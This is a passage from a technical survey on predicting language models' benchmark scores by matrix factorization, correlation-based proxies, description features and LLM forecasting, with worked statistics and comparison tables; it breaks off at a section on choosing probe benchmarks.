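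Difficulty was a poor guide to which benchmarks were predictable. BigCodeBench is hard, but its scores were largely predictable from other benchmarks. Scores on FinanceAgent and LabBench, which test specialized skills in finance and biology, were difficult to predict from the rest.

Running a few tasks from each benchmark was a strong alternative. Three representative tasks reproduced a benchmark's ranking of the 16 rows with an average correlation of 0.92. The correlation was 0.99 for WideSearch, whose tasks are similar, and 0.75 for CyberGym, whose tasks vary more.

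### A pretrained completion model

PMF learns its factors from scratch for every matrix. MatrixFormer, the completion model in *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model*, is trained on more than a million artificial matrices and can complete a new one without further training. It has 78 million parameters and is a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. The network updates its representation of each cell using first the other cells in its row and then those in its column, and repeats this eight times. It produces a probability distribution for each missing cell and uses the mean as the prediction.

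The paper compares MatrixFormer with kernel ridge regression, a form of regression that can fit curves, on four tables of benchmark scores. Both methods used 15 probe benchmarks. MatrixFormer explained more of the variance on an early BenchPress matrix and on the merged leaderboards, but less on MMLU's subjects and on the text-embedding tests.

Sparsity may explain the split, because ordinary regression works best when it has many complete rows to learn from. The merged leaderboards are only 31% full, while the MMLU table has no gaps. But the tables also differ in other ways, including size. The MMLU table has 5,452 models, while the artificial matrices have at most 2,000 rows. Four tables are too few to tell which difference matters.

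On film ratings, MatrixFormer's pretraining gave it no clear advantage over factorization with offsets, the same kind of model as BenchPress. Its RMSE on a small set of Netflix ratings was 0.867 stars, compared with 0.862 for factorization with offsets. MatrixFormer had the lowest error on the MovieLens ratings, but the paper describes the best methods as tied.

### Large misses

BenchPress's median error is 4.6 points, but some of its errors are much larger. If the errors followed a bell curve with this median, 90% would be below 11.3 points and 95% below 13.5. The actual errors are more spread out. Zeng and Papailiopoulos needed intervals about 27 points wide (13.5 on either side of the prediction) to contain 90% of the hidden scores, and about 35 points wide (17.5 on either side) to contain 95%. They needed these widths even though they made the intervals wider for predictions that looked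 riskier.

The large errors are concentrated in certain models and benchmarks. In a test of 84 models and 49 benchmarks, the median error was above 15% of the true score for 10 of the models and 14 of the benchmarks. The error for the least predictable model was about 40 times that for the most predictable one.

Percentage errors can make small misses on low scores look large. On OmniDocBench, where scores are close to zero, a regression on the most closely correlated benchmark had a median error of 2.4 points, which was 132% of the true score.

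Zhao and colleagues' results also show a long tail of large errors. With 20% of the scores hidden, PMF had an RMSE of 7.3 points and a mean absolute error of 5.1, a ratio of 1.43. If the errors followed a bell curve, the ratio would be 1.25.

The comparison ranks the 84 combinations only by median error. Two methods with the same median error can differ greatly in how often they miss by 20 points, so regression and factorization might not be nearly tied on large errors.

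## How similar two tasks must be for one to predict the other

Some benchmarks are hard to predict because no other benchmark's scores follow theirs closely. Task similarity is the correlation between two benchmarks' scores, which can be converted into a prediction error in score points.

### From correlation to error

Let x be a model's standardized score on a benchmark it has run, y its standardized score on the target benchmark, and r the correlation between the two. Suppose the prediction is bx, for some number b. The averages of x² and y² are 1 and the average of xy is r, so the average squared error is

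average of (y − bx)² = 1 − 2br + b²

This is lowest when b = r, which leaves 1 − r². Converted back to points, the RMSE is

error = s × √(1 − r²)

where s is the spread of the target benchmark, meaning the standard deviation of its scores across models. The table shows the result for a spread of 15 points.

| Correlation | Variance explained | Error (points) | Reduction compared with guessing the average |
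|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 16% | 13.7 | 8% |
| 0.7 | 49% | 10.7 | 29% |
| 0.9 | 81% | 6.5 | 56% |
| 0.95 | 90% | 4.7 | 69% |
| 0.99 | 98% | 2.1 | 86% |

A correlation can make predictions seem more accurate than they are. Jung and Lease follow a common convention in calling 0.7 "strong", but a correlation of 0.7 removes less than a third of the error. If the errors follow a bell curve, the median error is about two thirds of the RMSE, or 4.4 points at a correlation of 0.9. BenchPress has a similar median error of 4.6 points, but more large errors than a bell curve would have.

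The correlation needed for a given accuracy depends on the spread of the target's scores. To predict to within an RMSE of 5 points, r has to be 0.55 if the spread is 6 points, 0.94 if it is 15, and 0.99 if it is 30. Zeng and Papailiopoulos predicted each benchmark by fitting a line from its most closely correlated neighbour, and two of their results show the effect of spread. ComplexFuncBench has a correlation of 0.85 with tau-bench Airline, which also tests the use of software tools, but its median error was 11.4 points. HealthBench has a weaker correlation of −0.79 with its closest neighbour, a test of long documents, but its median error was only 2.8 points. The minus sign doesn't affect the formula, which squares r, but a negative correlation between two benchmarks is more likely to be an accident of which models ran both.

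The best slope for predicting one standardized score from another is their correlation, r, so the best prediction lies closer to the average than the score it is based on. Copying the standardized score unchanged, which means using a slope of 1, gives an average squared error of 2 − 2r. This is worse than guessing the average when r is below 0.5. When r is 0.9, copying is almost as accurate as using the best slope.

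Luck also limits the correlation. If models' scores on a 30-problem contest have a standard deviation of 15 points, the standard error of about 9 points accounts for 81/225, or 36%, of the variance. Even a perfect measure of the same ability would have a correlation of only √0.64 = 0.8 with the contest scores. Two benchmarks can therefore have a low correlation because one of them is short, even if they require the same abilities.

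### Several partial proxies

Few teams have to rely on a single benchmark. A proxy is a benchmark whose scores stand in for those of another, and Smola shows that a regression on several proxies explains at least as much variance as the best of them does alone. How much more depends on how far they overlap. If two proxies each have a correlation of r with the target and c with each other, together they explain

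2r² / (1 + c)

of its variance. Take two proxies with r = 0.7, each of which would leave an error of 10.7 points alone. If they are unrelated to each other, they explain 98% of the variance and the error falls to 2.1 points. This could happen if the target were an even mixture of two separate skills and each proxy measured one of them. If the proxies also have a correlation of 0.7 with each other, the error is 9.8 points. Five such proxies would lower it to 8.9, and no number of them could get it below 8.2.

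Nearly all benchmark scores rise with a model's general strength, so most sets of proxies measure largely the same thing. Adding another proxy of the same kind mainly averages out random variation in the scores. To improve the prediction much, a new proxy has to measure something the others don't.

A benchmark can help predict a target even if the two are uncorrelated. Suppose scores on maths word problems are 0.6 times reading ability plus 0.8 times maths ability, in standardized units, and the two abilities are unrelated. Word problems alone predict a pure maths test with a correlation of 0.8, which leaves an error of 9 points. A reading test alone doesn't help. But with both scores, a regression can subtract the reading part from the word-problem score and recover the maths part exactly. Smola found milder cases in real scores. When Smola added benchmarks one at a time to a set of proxies,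 10% to 14% of the remaining candidates' contributions grew after an addition instead of shrinking.

The next table shows how much variance one, five and ten proxies explained on held-out models in three of Smola's matrices. The errors in points assume a spread of 15.

| Scores | One proxy | Five proxies | Ten proxies |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU's 57 subjects | 86%, 5.6 points | 92%, 4.3 points | 94%, 3.5 points |
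| 56 text-embedding tests | 66%, 8.8 points | 77%, 7.2 points | 83%, 6.3 points |
| 114 benchmarks from nine leaderboards | 32%, 12.4 points | 61%, 9.3 points | 66%, 8.7 points |

The same proxies had to predict all the other benchmarks, so proxies chosen for one target could do better. Still, going from five to ten proxies improved the predictions little in the varied leaderboard collection, where the remaining error was more than half the spread in scores.

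### Predicting crowd workers' accuracy

Jung and Lease wanted to send each task to the online workers who would do it best, so they asked how similar tasks must be for prediction to work. They couldn't control the similarity between tasks in real data, so they began with simulations in which they could.

Each simulation drew the workers' accuracies from a Gaussian distribution with the same correlation between every pair of tasks. It then turned some workers into "spammers", whose accuracy was low and unrelated from task to task. The share of spammers ranged from 80% of the least accurate workers to none of the most accurate. At each level of similarity from 0.1 to 0.9, 1,000 simulations compared PMF and SVD with two simpler methods. One predicted a worker's accuracy on a task from the unweighted average of their accuracies on other tasks, and the other gave more weight to similar tasks.

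At a correlation of 0.1 between tasks, all the methods had an RMSE of 21 to 23 percentage points, and factorization was no better than averaging. Factorization began to outperform averaging at a correlation of about 0.4, and its advantage was large at 0.7. With very similar tasks and a nearly full matrix, PMF's error fell below 13 points.

Task similarity reduced prediction error only when enough of the matrix was filled. When only 10% was filled, errors were around 19 to 21 points whatever the similarity, and averaging was as good as factorization. Errors began to drop steeply when about 30% was filled. In a matrix of 5 tasks and 500 workers with 20% filled, factorization did no better than averaging, while in larger matrices with the same share filled, its error could fall below 15 points. Part of the reason is that, with 20% filled, the average worker has only one known accuracy in a 5-task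 matrix but six in a 30-task matrix.

The threshold of 0.4 doesn't apply directly to benchmarks. In the largest simulation, each task had about 600 known accuracies, enough to estimate how it relates to the others. BenchPress has only about 20 scores per benchmark, so a weak relationship between two benchmarks is much harder to estimate. The simulated tasks were also all equally similar, so there were no closer tasks to weight more heavily in the weighted average. A real benchmark is usually much more similar to some benchmarks than to others.

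Jung and Lease then used real data from three text-processing tasks on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The table covers the 54 workers who completed all three. The average correlation between tasks was 0.65.

| Method | RMSE (points) | Accuracy of the ten chosen workers |
|---|---|---|
| PMF | 21.1 | 92.6% |
| Average weighted by similarity | 26.7 | 79.3% |
| Plain average | 27.6 | 78.6% |
| Random choice | – | 68.6% |

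PMF's error was 24% lower than that of the plain average, a surprisingly large gain. If three tasks have the same average and spread, and each pair has a correlation of 0.65, the best linear prediction of one task from the other two has an error only about 4% lower than that of their plain average. Jung and Lease don't explain where the rest of the gain comes from, and they tested only three tasks and 54 workers, so PMF's advantage over averaging may well be smaller elsewhere.

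The contrast between the two columns of results is probably more reliable. Predictions with an error of 21 points are far too imprecise for reporting a worker's accuracy, but using them to choose ten workers cut the share of wrong answers from 31% to 7%.

Choosing the best candidates requires less accurate predictions than estimating their scores, for two reasons. First, an error that affects every candidate equally, such as predicting every score 10 points too high, doesn't change their ranking. Second, the benefit of choosing grows in proportion to the correlation between predicted and true scores, while the prediction error shrinks much more slowly. If predicted and true scores both follow a bell curve and their correlation is 0.7, picking the candidates with the highest predictions gains 70% of what a perfect choice would gain over a random one, but the error is just 29% smaller than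 from guessing the average. At a correlation of 0.4, the figures are 40% and 8%.

The simulated spammers had a similarly uneven effect. They raised the RMSE of both PMF and the weighted average by about 5 points but barely changed the accuracy of the workers chosen, because workers with poor records rarely came near the top. For language models, this suggests that a prediction too rough to publish as a score can still be good enough to decide which of 20 models deserve a full run. It may not be good enough to pick the single best model, since PMF was no better than averaging when Jung and Lease chose one worker instead of ten.

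### Similar scores and similar subjects

Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested whether benchmarks on the same subject are the best predictors of each other, for example whether other maths benchmarks best predict a maths benchmark. They removed parts of the BenchPress matrix and checked whether predictions got worse. For each target benchmark, they hid half of its scores and predicted them twice, with and without the removal. They then used a paired test to check whether the errors tended to shift in one direction. They counted a p-value below 0.01 as evidence of an effect, meaning that if the removal made no difference, a shift at least as large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

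| Scores removed | p-value for the error in points | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All benchmarks with a correlation of 0.85 or more with the target | below 0.001 | Worse |
| Three quarters of the target's own remaining scores | below 0.001 | Worse |
| Three quarters of the closest neighbour's scores on models it shares with the target | 0.035 | No clear effect |
| All benchmarks in the target's category | 0.725 | No detectable effect |

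They also found that benchmarks with a wider spread had larger errors, as the formula implies.

Removing benchmarks with scores similar to the target's made BenchPress's predictions worse, but removing benchmarks on the same subject as the target didn't make them detectably worse. Benchmarks in other subjects are apparently good enough proxies. This fits with the first latent factor mostly reflecting general strength, since almost any broad and difficult benchmark gives some indication of how strong a model is.

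Smola's results on MMLU support the same conclusion. When five subjects were used to predict the other 52, professional psychology was the best proxy for 27 and a section of miscellaneous questions for another 21, though neither has any special connection with most of the subjects it predicted. But the other three proxies were elementary mathematics, college mathematics and abstract algebra. The last two were not the best proxy for any other subject. The selection method added them because the earlier choices predicted them worst, so psychology scores are apparently a poor guide to some kinds of maths.

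The subject test on BenchPress covered only 43 target benchmarks, so it may have missed a real effect. It was also a milder test than removing the benchmarks with similar scores, which takes away the best evidence by design. The comparison was with the full matrix, so it doesn't show how much of the loss of accuracy came from losing close neighbours and how much from having fewer scores. Removing the same number of benchmarks at random would have separated the two effects.

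The categories are also a crude measure of subject. MathVista, which asks maths questions about images, is in the maths category, but its closest neighbour is MMMU, a vision benchmark, with a correlation of 0.99. Both require a model to read diagrams, which the label "maths" doesn't capture. Removing the maths benchmarks therefore leaves MathVista's closest neighbour in place.

On other matrices, whole groups were much harder to predict from benchmarks outside them. Smola held out one group of related benchmarks at a time and predicted it from five benchmarks in the remaining groups. The five explained 90% of the variance for MMLU's four broad areas, such as humanities and social sciences. They explained 67% for types of text-embedding task, such as retrieval and classification, and only 28% in the collection merged from nine leaderboards. Choosing the five specifically to predict the held-out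 group raised the last two figures to 71% and 37%.

These results suggest that the kind of task and the way it is run can matter more than the subject. MMLU's areas, which share a format, predict each other well. The results don't contradict the BenchPress test, which could use every benchmark left in the matrix and not just five. Also, most of the groups in the merged collection were separate leaderboards, with their own software and selection of models, rather than subjects.

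A shared subject still helps identify near-duplicate benchmarks. Two maths contests form one of the most predictable pairs in BenchPress, and two tests that count false statements in long answers form another. Each pair has a correlation above 0.99. In other cases, the subject is a weak substitute for scores. Forecasters fall back on a benchmark's description or data features when too few models have been tested on it.

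### Correlations from a few models

A correlation based on only 5 to 12 shared models, as many in BenchPress are, is very uncertain.

A standard way to calculate the uncertainty is Fisher's transformation:

z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

For Gaussian data, z is approximately Gaussian with a standard error of 1/√(n − 3), where n is the number of shared models. An observed correlation of 0.85 gives z = 1.256. With 8 shared models, the standard error is 0.447, so the 95% range for z is 1.256 ± 0.877, or 0.380 to 2.133. This corresponds to correlations from 0.36 to 0.97. The table repeats the calculation for other numbers of models and adds the prediction error that each range implies for a spread of 15 points.

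| Shared models | Range for a measured correlation of 0.85 | Implied error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.13 to 0.99 | 2.1 to 15.0 |
| 8 | 0.36 to 0.97 | 3.5 to 14.0 |
| 12 | 0.54 to 0.96 | 4.3 to 12.6 |
| 30 | 0.71 to 0.93 | 5.6 to 10.6 |
| 100 | 0.78 to 0.90 | 6.6 to 9.3 |

If a correlation of 0.85 is measured on 8 models, the proxy could be excellent or barely better than guessing the average. The Maths and Science correlation in the small example comes from three models, which is too few for the formula to give a range. The ranges in the table are probably too narrow for real benchmarks, because several versions of one company's model provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated models.

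The slope and intercept of the line are also uncertain. With 8 shared models, this uncertainty makes the error on a new model about 16% larger on average than s√(1 − r²), even when r is the true correlation.

Searching for the best neighbour favours correlations that are high by luck. Suppose a target has 100 candidate proxies, all unrelated to it, and shares five models with each. About seven of them would still show a correlation stronger than 0.85, positive or negative. Zeng and Papailiopoulos report that 127 of 132 benchmarks had at least one neighbour with a correlation that strong, and that the median correlation with the best neighbour was 0.97. They required only five shared models, so many of these figures must be too high. As a warning, they cite a correlation of 0.99, based on five leading models, between GDPval, which tests professional work, and WideSearch, which tests web search.

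Smola measured how wrong such estimates can be, using an older BenchPress matrix with 83 models and 49 benchmarks. The estimated correlations implied that five well-chosen benchmarks would explain 76% of the variance in the others. On held-out models, the figure was −8.5%, so the predictions were slightly worse than guessing each benchmark's average. Less than a quarter of the shortfall arose because some held-out models lacked scores on some of the five benchmarks. A simpler way of estimating the correlations raised the held-out figure to 30%. On MMLU, where thousands of models have scores on every subject, the expected and actual figures were both 92%.

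Factorization can work on a matrix whose individual correlations are unreliable partly because it has far fewer quantities to estimate. The 133 benchmarks in BenchPress form 8,778 pairs, too many to estimate a separate correlation for each reliably. Two latent factors require only 266 loadings, and each loading draws on all the models that have run the benchmark. Two benchmarks with hardly any models in common can still be linked through other benchmarks that share models with both. That may be why removing most of the closest neighbour's shared scores had no clear effect on BenchPress. However, the factors miss anything that only two benchmarks share.

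Checking whether one benchmark can serve as a proxy for another takes far more data than most pairs of benchmarks have. If the measured correlation is 0.95, a tester needs about 33 models with scores on both benchmarks to be reasonably sure that the true correlation is at least 0.9.

### Correlations among leading models

A correlation also depends on which models it covers. Suppose two benchmarks have a correlation of 0.9 across all models, from tiny ones to the best available, and the target has a spread of 15 points. Now take only the leading models, and suppose their spread on the predicting benchmark is a third as large. If the same line fits them, with errors of the same size, the correlation within this group is

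0.9 × ⅓ / √((0.9 × ⅓)² + 1 − 0.9²) = 0.3 / √0.28 = 0.57

The correlation falls from 0.9 to 0.57 within the leading group because those models' scores vary less, an effect statisticians call restriction of range. The prediction error is still 6.5 points, so the fall doesn't mean that the benchmarks have stopped measuring similar things. Guessing the average was off by 15 points across all models, but guessing the leading group's own average is off by only 7.9, and the proxy reduces that error by less than a fifth.

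The error in points is therefore a better guide than the correlation when a team wants to estimate a model's score. A team that can accept an error of 6.5 points can use the proxy for both leading and weak models, even if the correlation among leading models is low. The correlation within the group of candidates matters when the team is choosing between models. A proxy with a correlation of 0.9 across the whole range of models gives 90% of the benefit of a perfect choice when the candidates span that range, but only 57% when they are all leading models.

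The real loss may be greater, because leading models often score close to 100 on older benchmarks. If the candidates all score between 95 and 99 on the proxy, much of the difference between them is luck, so a line fitted to weaker models is little help in predicting how they will differ on the target task.

One benchmark can predict how leading models compare on another only if the two benchmarks are extremely similar. For their scores to correlate at 0.9 among the leading models, they would have to correlate at about 0.99 across all models, which corresponds to an error of 2.4 points.

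## Benchmarks that few or no models have run

Measuring how similar two benchmarks are requires scores from models that have run both. Few or no models have run a new benchmark, so predicting its scores requires other evidence.

### An empty column

Suppose no model has run Law, the new benchmark added to the small example. Its loadings then stay at the prior mean of zero, like the factors of a model with no scores, so PMF predicts the average score on Law for every model.

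No model has a score on Law, so nobody knows the average and standard deviation needed to turn a standardized prediction into points. BenchPress does slightly better, because its offsets would still rank the models on Law by their average standardized score on other benchmarks. That ranking may be reasonable, since generally strong models tend to do well on most benchmarks, but it would be the same for every benchmark with no scores, and it wouldn't give a score in points.

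### What a few reference models add

The owner of a new benchmark can run it on a few reference models. If its scores have a standard deviation of 15 points across models, the average of five randomly chosen models has a standard error of 15/√5 = 6.7 points. Every prediction for the benchmark starts from this average, so it includes this error in addition to any error in the estimated factors. The standard deviation estimated from those five models, which sets how far apart the predictions lie, is also uncertain by about a third.

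With eight models, the minimum for a benchmark in the BenchPress matrix, the standard error of the benchmark's average is 5.3 points. Reducing it to 2.5 points takes 36 models. Zeng and Papailiopoulos hide half of each model's scores in their main test, so a benchmark with eight scores keeps only about four, which raises the standard error to 7.5 points.

The reference models' scores on other benchmarks help because they show how strong each model is. Suppose general strength, in standard deviations from the average model, has a correlation of 0.9 with scores on the new benchmark. Scores then scatter by about 6.5 points around the line that predicts them from strength. The table shows the error from fitting that line to five reference models by ordinary regression without a penalty.

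| Strength of the reference models | Strength of the predicted model | Error in the line (points) | Error including scatter (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.2, −0.6, 0, 0.6, 1.2 | 0 | 2.9 | 7.1 |
| −1.2, −0.6, 0, 0.6, 1.2 | 1 | 4.5 | 7.9 |
| 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 7.1 |
| 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4 | 0 | 24.8 | 25.7 |

Scores from five leading models are enough to predict another leading model's score, but the five are too similar to determine the slope of the line, so they are nearly useless for predicting an average model's score. PMF's penalty would flatten the line, which would prevent the wild extrapolation in the last row. But PMF would then predict roughly the leading models' average for every model, which is about 16 points too high for an average model.

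Reference models should therefore cover a wide range of strength. Zhao and colleagues found that adding the full results of a strong model, such as GPT-4, improved PMF's predictions more than adding those of a weaker one. But they added one model at a time to a matrix that already had scores for many weaker models, so their finding is not a reason to choose only strong ones.

### Adding descriptions to the factorization

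Constrained PMF uses descriptions of the models and benchmarks as well as their scores. Mnih and Salakhutdinov proposed the idea for customers who had rated very few films. In the version that Zhao and colleagues use, the descriptions shift the latent vectors:

uᵢ′ = uᵢ + hᵢY

vⱼ′ = vⱼ + gⱼX

Here hᵢ is a list of numbers describing model i, such as its size, and gⱼ is a similar list for benchmark j. The matrices Y and X convert these features into shifts. Fitting estimates Y and X together with the latent vectors. The prediction is uᵢ′·vⱼ′.

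For a benchmark with no scores, vⱼ is still zero, but gⱼX usually isn't, because the fit estimates X from other benchmarks. Suppose there is one factor and two yes-or-no features, "multiple choice" and "professional knowledge", with learned shifts of 0.5 and 0.3. If Law has both features, its loading is 0.8 instead of zero, and a model with a factor of 0.93 should score 0.74 standard deviations above Law's average. If the columns are standardized, that average is still unknown, and estimating it would take a second regression that predicts benchmarks' average scores from their descriptions.

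Zhao and colleagues described each model by its size, its family and its vision encoder, the part that processes images. For the data sets, they used a neural network to turn short descriptions, or the images and questions themselves, into lists of numbers. They then grouped data sets with similar numbers and used the groups as features.

Model and data set features reduced prediction error when scores were scarce. With 95% of the scores hidden, they lowered the RMSE on accuracy from 22.3 to 18.8 points, and with 90% hidden, from 16.1 to 14.5. With only 20% hidden, they raised it from 8.1 to 8.7. Most of the gain came from the model features, and the data set features added very little. Many of the models are variants of a few designs, so a model's family and encoder nearly identify its closest relatives. Grouping data sets by content is probably less informative because a shared subject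 only weakly predicts similar scores.

Zhao and colleagues also grouped the models and data sets by their complete results, including the hidden ones, to find out how much better features could improve the predictions. These "oracle" features gave clearly lower errors than the practical ones. Better practical features could close some of this gap, but perhaps not all of it, since the oracle features contain information about the hidden results.

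### Why new data sets looked easy

Zhao and colleagues then added seven newer models and seven data sets from four newer benchmarks, which cover maths, reasoning about images, and video. They gave the predictor all the old models' scores on the old data sets, plus 20% or 50% of the scores that involved a new model or data set. The table shows the RMSE on the rest of those scores. "Constrained PMF" in the table also includes the Bayesian priors.

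| Method | Share known | New models, old data sets | Old models, new data sets | New models, new data sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Global mean" | 20% | 0.390 | 0.043 | 0.106 |
| "Mean of means" | 20% | 0.303 | 0.037 | 0.084 |
| PMF | 20% | 0.326 | 0.032 | 0.047 |
| Constrained PMF | 20% | 0.297 | 0.033 | 0.039 |
| "Global mean" | 50% | 0.389 | 0.045 | 0.090 |
| "Mean of means" | 50% | 0.311 | 0.039 | 0.073 |
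| PMF | 50% | 0.265 | 0.031 | 0.034 |
| Constrained PMF | 50% | 0.228 | 0.030 | 0.034 |

The errors on new data sets are about a tenth of those for new models, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that new data sets are easier to predict. They suggest this is because the new data sets are hard, so most models get low scores that vary little. That explanation weakens their conclusion, because if every model scores between 15% and 25%, guessing 20% is never off by more than 5 points.

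The two columns also use different scales. All the new data sets use accuracy, but 27 of the 176 old ones use BARTScore, which has much larger errors. A fairer comparison is how much each method improves on the "global mean". With 20% of the scores known, constrained PMF lowers the error by 24% for new models and 23% for new data sets. With 50% known, it lowers the error by 41% for new models and 33% for new data sets, so by this measure the new data sets were no easier to predict than the new models.

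The table also doesn't cover benchmarks that only a handful of models have run. With 20% of the scores known, each new data set has scores from about 20 of the old models. In a separate test with no scores for the new models or data sets, the features improved predictions slightly when only the model or only the data set was new. When both were new, the predictions were worse than predicting the global mean. Zhao and colleagues argue that this case is rare, because a new model or benchmark usually comes with a few scores.

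### Earlier work on languages and tasks

The clearest test of an empty row or column is in *Performance Prediction via Bayesian Matrix Factorisation for Multilingual Natural Language Processing Tasks* (Schram, Beck and Cohn, 2023). The paper used a complete table of scores for parsers, programs that analyse the grammar of sentences. The rows were 30 training languages, and the columns were the same 30 languages used for testing. The features included the amount of data, the overlap in vocabulary and several measures of distance between languages. The results table compares the paper's non-Bayesian factorization with an earlier method that applies decision trees to the features alone.

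| Hidden scores | Factorization | Factorization with features | Features only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random cells | 3.4 | 2.3 | 6.2 |
| All scores for one test language | 11.9 | 6.8 | 10.6 |
| All scores for one training language | 13.3 | 11.2 | 8.1 |

Factorization's RMSE more than tripled when a whole row or column was missing. Schram and colleagues explain that the missing language's latent vector keeps its small random starting values because there are no scores to update it. A test language is the closer parallel to a benchmark, and when one was missing, adding language features cut the error by over 40%. Unlike constrained PMF, the model adds these features as a separate sum to the product of the factors, so they can supply part of the missing average. But the same features reduced the Bayesian version's error on unseen test languages only from 10.9 to 10.7. Benchmarks also have no standard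 features comparable to the distance between two languages.

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues added descriptions of models and tasks to the data used to predict language models' scores. They collected 12 facts about each of 72 models and 4 about each of 29 tasks, such as the ability the task tests and the number of worked examples in the prompt. Adding these facts to a neural version of matrix factorization made its predictions more accurate. They also tried predicting from the descriptions alone, a method that could in principle be applied to a task with no scores.

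Their test didn't cover that case, however, because it hid individual scores rather than whole tasks. Even without descriptions, the predicted rank on their matrix was exactly right 45% of the time and within two places 84% of the time. There is also little data for learning from task descriptions, because 29 tasks provide only 29 examples of how a description relates to a task's difficulty, however many models the matrix has. Model descriptions had many gaps because developers often keep the details secret.

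### Forecasting from the description alone

*Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models* tests forecasts made without a score matrix. The researchers collected 2,290 pairs from research papers, each consisting of a description of an evaluation and the score GPT-4 or GPT-4o got on it. The descriptions cover the task, the source of the questions, the scoring and the prompting method, but leave out the benchmark's name and any results. The researchers then asked other language models to forecast each score from its description.

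GPT-5's forecasts of results published in 2025 were off by 14.8 points on average, compared with 23.0 for always guessing the test set's average score and 21.2 for a method that looked for benchmarks with similar descriptions. In a small side study, seven PhD students were off by 19.6 points, compared with 21.7 for guessing the average on the same scores.

GPT-5's forecasts depend on plausible signs of difficulty. When the researchers increased the number of answer options from 2 to 20 in 50 descriptions and changed nothing else, the forecasts fell by 15.6 points on average. Among the 100 largest errors on accuracy scores, 34% came from staying too close to the score for random guessing, and 32% from underestimating how mistakes add up over several steps. The second kind of error is a concern for agent benchmarks, where a single task can take dozens of steps.

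Running a model on a few of a benchmark's questions predicts its score about as accurately as these forecasts do. If a model would get half of a benchmark's questions right, its score on eight random questions is off by about 14 points on average. Eight tasks on an agent benchmark would cost about $210 at the average price per task for Claude Fable 5.2. Forecasts from text are therefore most useful before a benchmark exists, when there are no questions to run. The paper recommends them as a rough guide to which benchmarks are worth building.

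A forecast also adds little once a few models have run the benchmark. If it estimated the benchmark's average as accurately as GPT-5 estimated single scores, combining it with one reference model's score would lower the standard error from 15 to 11.7 points. With five reference models' scores, the forecast would lower the error only from 6.7 to 6.3 points. GPT-5.5's forecasts on the BenchPress matrix were far more accurate, but they used other models' scores.

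GPT-5 may have seen some of the answers, and the researchers checked for this in several ways:

- They compared papers from 2023 and 2024 with papers published after GPT-5's training data ends. The average error was almost the same, 14.7 and 14.8 points.
- They audited GPT-5's built-in web search and found that it could identify about 70% of the source papers. They replaced it with a search tool that excludes those papers, which lowered the error only slightly, to 14.0 points.
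- They forecast 79 results from newly released papers before search engines had indexed them. The average error was 15.0 points, compared with 25.5 for guessing the average.

Memorized scores are therefore unlikely to explain most of the accuracy. Many of the 2025 papers used older benchmarks, and GPT-5 might be able to estimate their difficulty from its training data even without their names. But the error was only slightly higher on benchmarks introduced in the same paper, at 15.1 points compared with 14.7.

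### Combining factorization with an agent

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *STAR*, combined constrained PMF with a language model that adjusts its predictions. Their matrix has 285 models that handle images and text and 28 benchmarks, with about three quarters of the cells filled. For each prediction, STAR works as follows:

1. Search tools collect documents about the model and the benchmark, such as technical reports, and filter out any benchmark scores.
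2. A text encoder turns the documents into 1,024 numbers for the model and 1,024 for the benchmark. These serve as the features in constrained PMF.
3. GPT-5.1 compares the resulting prediction with the scores of models from the same family and of models with similar results. It proposes an adjustment and a confidence between 0 and 1.
4. The final score is the prediction plus the adjustment multiplied by the confidence.

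For example, constrained PMF predicted that InternVL3-78B would score 95.65 on MMBench, a general test of image understanding. Models of similar size scored 86.8 to 88.2, so GPT-5.1 lowered the prediction to 88.65, which was within 0.15 points of the true score.

In the main test, the benchmarks had many scores but each new model had only one or two. The RMSE was 12.8 points for PMF, 10.0 for constrained PMF and 8.8 for STAR. The benchmark descriptions again helped little, lowering constrained PMF's error from 10.2 to 10.0 points.

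Wang and colleagues also hid every score on certain benchmarks. The table gives the RMSE in points, with the rank correlation between predicted and true scores in brackets.

| Hidden benchmarks | PMF | Constrained PMF | STAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths (one benchmark) | 44.2 (0.23) | 48.6 (0.08) | 14.7 (0.72) |
| Reading text in images (three) | 50.7 (0.11) | 45.0 (0.44) | 25.2 (0.41) |
| Chinese (three) | 45.4 (0.04) | 42.3 (0.50) | 16.9 (0.47) |

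PMF's errors are what one would expect from an empty column. On maths, its predictions were off by 40 points on average, which would fit predictions near zero on a benchmark with middling scores. Descriptions improved the ranking in two of the three groups but left the predictions more than 40 points off, because they did not supply the missing average. In those two groups, STAR ranked the scores no better than constrained PMF did, so its advantage there came from getting their overall level roughly right.

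A much simpler method, such as predicting each model's average score on its other benchmarks, might also have got the level right. Wang and colleagues don't report how accurate that would have been, and PMF with an empty column is a very weak baseline. The Chinese group was also easier to predict than a truly new benchmark would be, since it included the Chinese version of MMBench while the English version stayed in the matrix.

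They also used STAR to choose the ten best of the 285 models on the maths benchmark. It found 82% of the true top ten at 3.5% of the cost of testing every model, while testing a random quarter of the models found 24%. Again, they report no comparison with choosing the ten models that have the best average on other benchmarks.

It is unclear how STAR estimated the general level of scores on a fully hidden benchmark. GPT-5.1 normally compares a prediction with other models' scores on the same benchmark, but here there were none. Wang and colleagues credit STAR's use of related benchmarks, but GPT-5.1 could also have memorized published scores. Their main test guarded against this by predicting scores only for models released after GPT-5.1's training data ends, in September 2024. The hidden-benchmark test does not, because it covers all 285 models, about two thirds of them released before 2025,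 and well-known benchmarks such as MathVista. Repeating it on a benchmark published after September 2024 would rule out memorization.

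## New models: which benchmarks to run and how far the rest can be inferred

A new model starts with an empty row, much as a new benchmark starts with an empty column, but the model's owner can fill in part of the row by running some benchmarks. Each run gives a score, and the loadings learned from earlier models turn that score into evidence about all the other benchmarks. The procedure has four steps:

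1. Use the scores of earlier models to choose a few probe benchmarks.
2. Run them on the new model, with prompts and software as close as possible to those behind the existing scores.
3. Standardize the new scores with each column's existing mean and standard deviation, then estimate the new model's factors by ridge regression, keeping the benchmarks' loadings fixed.
4. Multiply the factors by the loadings of the remaining benchmarks and convert the results to score points.

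The regression and multiplication are routine, but it is hard to choose which benchmarks to run and to know whether the loadings still apply to a model better than the earlier ones.

### Running the most uncertain benchmark first

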